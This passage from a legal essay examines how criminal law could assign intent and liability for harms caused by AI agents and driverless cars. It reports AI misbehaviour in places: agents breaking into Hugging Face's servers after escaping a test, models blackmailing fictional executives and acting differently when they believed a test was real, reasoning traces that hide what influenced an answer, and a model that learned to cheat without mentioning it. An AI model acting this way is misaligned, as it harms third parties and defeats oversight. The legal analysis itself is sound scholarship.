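The alternative is to use the machine's goals in a case against somebody else, without changing the machine's legal status. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) favours this approach. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and would then attribute responsibility to humans or institutions. The law firm Jones Walker summarises the paper's central point as separating status (whether the system is a legal person) from attribution (whose intent and responsibility the law recognises).

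By most functional tests, the agents in July intended to get into Hugging Face's servers, because getting in was a means of reaching what they were looking for. But a legislature would have to change the rules of attribution, as Diamantis proposes for companies, before the agents' intention could count as their developer's.

The system's goals can still be evidence of a human's state of mind. If a test shows that a trading program counts every filled order as a loss, a trader who reads the report and leaves the program running is in much the same position as Coscia. Ashton points out that a generally accepted definition would also make it harder to plead ignorance, because a firm that suspected spoofing and refused to run the standard test might be wilfully blind. In both examples, the conviction depends on a human's state of mind, so nobody is punished for the machine's goals alone.

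Machine intent could also help the defence. Lagioia and Sartor suggest that if a car deliberately damages someone's property to save its passenger's life, the human who would otherwise face a sanction might rely on the car's justification.

### What a court could rely on

Lagioia and Sartor describe three ways to prove a system's intention: inspecting its internal workings, asking it for a report, and presuming that it intended the natural and probable consequences of its acts. Investigators can partly see what software intended by inspecting it, whereas the trial judge in *R v Moloney* (1985), a murder case, reminded jurors that they could not open a man's head to see what he intended.

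The presumption is the easiest to use and the least likely to be accepted by a criminal court. English law abandoned it for human defendants in 1967, and in *Sandstrom v Montana* (1979) the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. If a system's state of mind became an element of a crime charged against its developer, the developer could fairly argue that the prosecution should have to prove it too.

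Internal records are the best evidence when they exist. If the driverless taxi's software scored its manoeuvres, the log might contain the figures in the table and the software's estimate of whether the fire engine could pass. But a large neural network may go from camera images to steering commands without producing anything an investigator can read as a reason. The company may also have updated the software since then without keeping a copy of the version that was driving.

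An investigator can instead rerun the situation. Ward and colleagues give a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour. The investigator would put the taxi's software in a simulator, change the scene so that the oncoming vehicle waits whatever the taxi does, and see whether the taxi still blocks the street. If it leaves a gap, the blocking was probably a means of making others wait. This inference is guaranteed to hold only for an agent that always makes the best choice, and real systems make mistakes. Many also include some randomness. A hundred reruns might produce sixty blockages and forty gaps, and the court would have to decide what that proved about the original incident.

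A model might also behave better in a courtroom rerun than it did in the original incident if it treats the rerun as a test. According to the Law Commission, some of the models that blackmailed fictional executives in tests behaved worse when told that the situation was real.

The remaining possible evidence of intent is the system's own account of its reasoning, which may be unreliable. AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and METR's investigators studied the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the Law Commission warns that a model's explanation of its own output is "not necessarily reliable", and experiments support the warning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into exam questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about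 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are old now, and the figures for current ones may be quite different.

So an omission from an agent's reasoning proves little, but an explicit statement is better evidence. If the taxi's software had written that it would stay across the road to make the other vehicle wait, a jury could reasonably believe it, especially if the reruns were consistent with it.

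Developers can also make this evidence unreliable without meaning to. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A company that trains its agents to keep incriminating statements out of their reasoning, perhaps only to make them sound better behaved, could end up with agents whose records look innocent whatever they do.

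## Should the law stop asking for intent?

If courts had to establish a machine's intent, they would depend on logs, reruns of the system and its written reasoning, any of which can mislead. Legislatures can avoid this problem by creating offences that don't require a guilty mind behind the harmful act. Such offences already exist, though lawmakers wrote most of them with human wrongdoers in mind. They take four main forms, which lead to different results when a driverless taxi blocks a narrow street and delays a fire engine while a house burns down.

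### Failing to prevent somebody else's crime

Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies when a person associated with the organisation commits a fraud, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Associates are employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services on its behalf. An organisation is large if it has at least two of turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees.

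The prosecution does not have to show that any manager knew of the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The only penalty is a fine. Parliament had already used the same model for bribery in 2010 and tax evasion in 2017.

The offence of failing to prevent fraud partly fills a gap in the example of the AI system that sends investors false figures. A junior employee who notices the lies and keeps the system running to help the company is not senior enough to make the company guilty under section 250. But if that employee has committed fraud, the company may be guilty of failing to prevent it. If nobody notices the lies, the company has not committed this offence, because there was no fraud to prevent.

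Section 199 does not cover obstruction, but Parliament could create a similar offence for blocking emergency services. A company could then be guilty if its remote assistant deliberately left the taxi in the street to protect the company's statistics. The prosecution would have to prove the assistant's offence but would not have to charge the assistant, which would help if the assistant worked abroad. A company whose software froze without anyone knowing would still be innocent.

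Parliament could also define the offence so that it doesn't require a human offender. A company might be guilty if an AI system under its control entered somebody else's computer without permission, unless the company proved that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to show after the attack on Hugging Face that its precautions were reasonable despite the warnings in May and June.

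Prosecutors have been slow to use these offences. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins (2026) found no reported prosecutions or settlements for failure to prevent fraud in nearly a year. The first prosecution for the tax offence came in August 2025, eight years after Parliament created it. The defendant, Bennett Verby Ltd, has a provisional trial date in September 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

### Running an organisation badly

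In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its operator, P&O, failed because the prosecution could not show that any one person senior enough to embody the company was guilty. Parliament later replaced the requirement that one such person be guilty.

Under section 1 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (2007), an organisation is guilty if "the way in which its activities are managed or organised" causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect, and senior management's failings must be a substantial part of the breach. There is no separate defence, but the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007) rule out liability where an organisation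 had reasonable safeguards and a death happened anyway.

The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone foresaw the death or was reckless. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*, prosecutors can also add together the failings of several people. This is easier to justify than pooling employees' knowledge, as in *Bank of New England*, because the jury judges how badly the organisation was run, not what it knew. Earlier near misses, cost cutting and breaches of the company's own procedures can all be evidence.

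A test of gross carelessness would have suited the death of Elaine Herzberg if it had happened in England. Prosecutors would not have needed to find somebody at Uber who understood the danger. The jury would have considered whether it was grossly careless to switch off the automated braking and rely on one person to stay alert.

It would apply to the fire engine case only if somebody died. If a resident died in the house, a judge would first have to decide whether the taxi company owed a duty of care to a person its car never touched. The prosecution would then have to prove that the five-minute delay contributed more than minimally to the death. As with the 2006 Act on emergency workers, repeated reports of the same fault would weaken the company's case.

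### Moving liability to the manufacturer

France changed its road code in 2021 to make manufacturers responsible for some of what self-driving cars do. Under Legifrance's *Code de la route* (2022), the driver is generally not liable for the car's manoeuvres while an automated system controls it within its conditions of use. Article L123-2 makes the manufacturer or its representative liable instead, on different terms for serious and minor offences.

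If the car kills or injures someone, the manufacturer can be guilty of unintentionally causing the death or injury, but only if the prosecution proves fault under article 121-3 of the criminal code. For a company, that means carelessness, negligence or breach of a safety duty, judged by the care normally expected of someone in its position. For minor traffic offences, the manufacturer owes the fine without proof of fault. The code already had a similar rule for registered owners, who may have to pay for an offence without being criminally responsible for it or getting a criminal record.

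The manufacturer is not automatically liable for deaths and injuries when the system is on, although the transport ministry's short summary of the reform, *Ordonnance n° 2021-443 du 14 avril 2021* (2021), gives the impression that it is. Crimes of intent do not pass to the manufacturer at all, because the relevant article of the law covers only unintentional harm and minor offences.

In July 2025 France created a separate offence of road homicide for drivers who kill unintentionally in aggravated circumstances, such as while drunk or at least 30 kilometres per hour over the limit. The *LOI no 2025-622 du 9 juillet 2025 créant l’homicide routier* (2025) moved these cases from older articles into new ones and added the new articles to the list of offences for which a self-driving car's manufacturer can be liable, so the reform largely preserved the manufacturer's existing liability. Speeding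 could apply to a self-driving car, but most of the circumstances describe human failings, such as being drunk, taking drugs or driving without a licence, that seem hard to apply to one.

Under the French rules, a person in the driving seat remains responsible for giving way to emergency vehicles and obeying the police, even while the system is driving. In those cases the manufacturer does not even owe the fine. According to the Automobile Club Association's *Véhicules autonomes un pas dans la mobilité de demain*, the driver risks a €35 fine and the immobilisation of the vehicle. In the fire engine case, the odd result is that the person in the seat may be fined for a stop that the software made.

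That person must also be ready to take over at all times. Because people may grow complacent when they rely on automation, this requirement removes much of the protection that the reform offers. Britain's Act does not expect a user-in-charge to listen for sirens.

A taxi with an empty driving seat has no driver to fine. France's separate rules for automated transport services allow only an authorised person with the right driving licence to intervene remotely. After a call from the fire service, attention would probably turn to that person.

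### Strict liability with a defence of diligence

Workplace safety law demands the most from a company. Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that their businesses do not expose people they don't employ to health or safety risks. Once the prosecution proves that the business created a risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An employer can be convicted even if nobody was hurt, as in the Science Museum case.

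In the fire engine case, the prosecution would have to show that the delay endangered people in or near the burning house. The company would then have to explain why its software could not reverse out of a narrow street or, if it staffed its fleet as Waymo does, why it had only one remote assistant for every 43 cars. This is the charge most likely to succeed, but the offence is meant to protect people's health and safety, so it would rarely fit an AI agent that copies a company's data.

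Some other statutes offer the defence that Tesco used when it blamed its store manager. A company could not use it to blame its AI system, because the defence requires "another person", but it might blame the supplier.

In 2018 a committee reviewing Singapore's criminal code proposed a new offence for people in charge of a computer program that is likely to injure someone, or to cause "danger or annoyance to the public". They could be jailed for up to a year if they knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this. A remote assistant who ignored the fire service's call could be guilty. But almost any program used by millions of people is likely to annoy some of them, and the proposal did not define reasonable steps. In 2021 a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law suggested workplace safety law as another possible model.

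| Type of offence | What the prosecution must prove | How the company can escape conviction | Likely result for the blocked fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent | An associate committed the crime to benefit the company or its clients | Prove reasonable procedures | Guilty only if someone such as the remote assistant obstructed it deliberately, and only if Parliament created the offence |
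| Organisational fault | Gross mismanagement caused a death | Raise a reasonable doubt about the breach, the duty or the cause | No offence unless somebody dies |
| Transfer to the manufacturer (France) | Fault, for death or injury; only the breach, for minor offences | Take normal care, for death or injury | A person in the driving seat pays |
| Strict liability with a diligence defence | The business exposed people to danger | Prove that it could not reasonably have done more | Conviction is quite possible |

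### Conviction without blame

The main objection to these offences is that criminal punishment should depend on guilt. In France, the rule that people are criminally liable only for their own acts has constitutional force, according to a government reply to a member of the Assemblée nationale. Sachoulidou discusses the doctrine of permissible risk, which protects people who cause harm by taking a risk that society accepts. Without some such limit, a driverless taxi company would commit a crime whenever one of its cars hurt somebody.

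Most of the four models have such a limit. A company that manages its risks properly has a defence, or has not committed the offence at all. The conviction then rests on a real organisational failing, though not on a decision to cause harm. The defendant is usually a company, which cannot go to prison.

The reply is weaker when the company has to prove its defence. In an ordinary trial, reasonable doubt leads to an acquittal, but under section 199 a company is guilty if the evidence about its procedures is evenly balanced, so a well-run business with poor records risks conviction. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring the company only to produce some evidence of reasonable procedures, leaving the prosecution to disprove the defence. The case for keeping a mental element is much stronger for individuals, who can go to prison.

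### The name of the offence

Even if a company deserves punishment, the name of the crime may misdescribe what it did. People understand fraud as deliberate deception and hacking as deliberate intrusion, so convicting a developer of computer trespass because its agents escaped from a test would suggest that the developer had planned a break-in.

An offence's name should describe what the defendant actually did wrong. "Failure to prevent fraud" does this fairly well, and a developer could similarly be guilty of "failure to contain" its agents. But a name can understate the harm, as "traffic infraction" does when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian. "Corporate manslaughter" is a better name where managers were grossly at fault.

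### Fines as a running cost

A company may prefer paying fines to fixing a problem. Suppose leaving out a safeguard saves it £5 million and carries a one in ten chance of conviction. The fine would have to exceed £50 million for the expected fine to be more than the saving, but the sentencing range for corporate manslaughter ends at £20 million.

A recent bribery case shows how rare and slow such penalties are. In spring 2026, after an eight-year investigation, the manufacturer Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs for failing to prevent bribery connected with contracts in Algeria. *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that this was only the twelfth agreement of its kind, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets agreed conditions.

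Companies can also face non-financial sanctions. Ultra must report on its anti-bribery programme for three years, and a court that convicts a company of corporate manslaughter can order it to fix the problem and publicise the conviction. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, courts can also convict directors and managers whose neglect contributed to the company's offence. This gives executives a personal reason to prevent offences, without making them criminals whenever their software fails.

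### Discouraging companies from reporting incidents

The prospect of a criminal trial could make robotaxi companies and AI developers less open. If prosecutors could use any report against them, their lawyers would advise them to write down and disclose less.

As first published, the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025) promised companies that reported promptly and co-operated fully a chance to avoid prosecution by negotiating an agreement, except in exceptional circumstances. But Ultra reported itself in 2018 and still spent eight years under investigation, so another company might reasonably wonder whether to come forward.

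A better rule would make reporting part of the defence. A company that had hidden earlier incidents could not claim that its procedures were reasonable, and a company's prompt report of a near miss could not by itself prove its procedures inadequate. Companies would still fear some reports, but they would risk more by staying silent. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act is harsher and makes it a crime to withhold required safety information.

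### Regulators and civil courts

For driverless cars, regulators can often do more than criminal courts. Britain's Act and California's permit rules both let regulators act against a company without proving anyone's intent. Switzerland has also chosen detailed regulation. Its parliament gave the government the necessary powers in 2023, and the transport department explained the rules in *Ordonnance sur la conduite automatisée* (2024). A regulator can act within days on a fault that would take years to bring to trial. A new crime of blocking fire engines by software would add little to regulators' powers.

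Civil courts can compensate the victim, which a regulator may be unable to do, and they have more freedom to divide responsibility. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes different rules depending on whether a person used an AI agent purely as a tool, planned the work with it, or had no part in what it did on its own. If the agent was purely a tool, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply. In criminal law, these distinctions would matter only if they showed who had the required mental element.

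Regulation depends on regulators having a permission they can withdraw. A robotaxi company needs one to put its cars on the road, but a developer generally needs no licence to test AI agents on its own computers. A civil suit such as California's against OpenAI may fill the gap, if the court accepts that the attack was a public nuisance.

The case for a new offence is therefore strongest for AI agents. The offence could apply only to companies, and only when an agent under their control did serious damage or broke into another system. A company that had taken reasonable precautions would have a defence. Computer trespass itself would still require proof of intent.

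Nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable for systems that change every few months, so developers could be tried for missing a safeguard that experts recommended only afterwards. For fraud, the 2023 Act requires the government to publish guidance on procedures. Parliament could require the same for AI agents before the offence took effect, and the court would then have to judge a company by the guidance available when it ran the test.

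### Agents that nobody answers for

Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain think the law should first sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. Weinstock explains the idea in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) by comparing AI systems to dogs and their wild relatives.

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
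|---|---|---|
| Low danger | Pomeranian: an airline chatbot that offers a discount by mistake | Fox: an agent that spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| High danger | Pit bull: a driverless car or a military system | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

The comparison concerns civil liability, so it has little bearing on intent, but it does show where changing the mental element would help. Every offence discussed above needs a defendant, so removing intent would help prosecutors when an agent has an owner, like a pit bull, but not when it has none, like a wolf. Weinstock expects some agents to end up without an owner because thousands of them pass work to one another, or because people set them running and forget about them.

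*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. The attack is closer to the case of a pit bull that slipped its lead, because OpenAI had started the agents, could stop them and is now answering for them in court.

Krook takes a similar idea from the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. A user who knew that an AI agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be responsible for what followed. One weakness Krook sees is that a user could not have known of the danger if the agent had never misbehaved before. The Act makes a tiger's keeper liable whether or not that tiger has ever attacked anyone. A legislature could likewise list types of AI agent, such as those able to break into computers, but careful users would then be liable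 as well as careless ones.

Weinstock suggests that websites could deal with ownerless agents by turning away any agent that does not identify the person responsible for it. A bank might refuse such an agent entirely, while a shop might let it browse but not buy. He also raises the possibility of incorporating AI systems so that people could sue them, but Rajagopalan's objection to legal personality, quoted in Marginal Revolution, applies here too.
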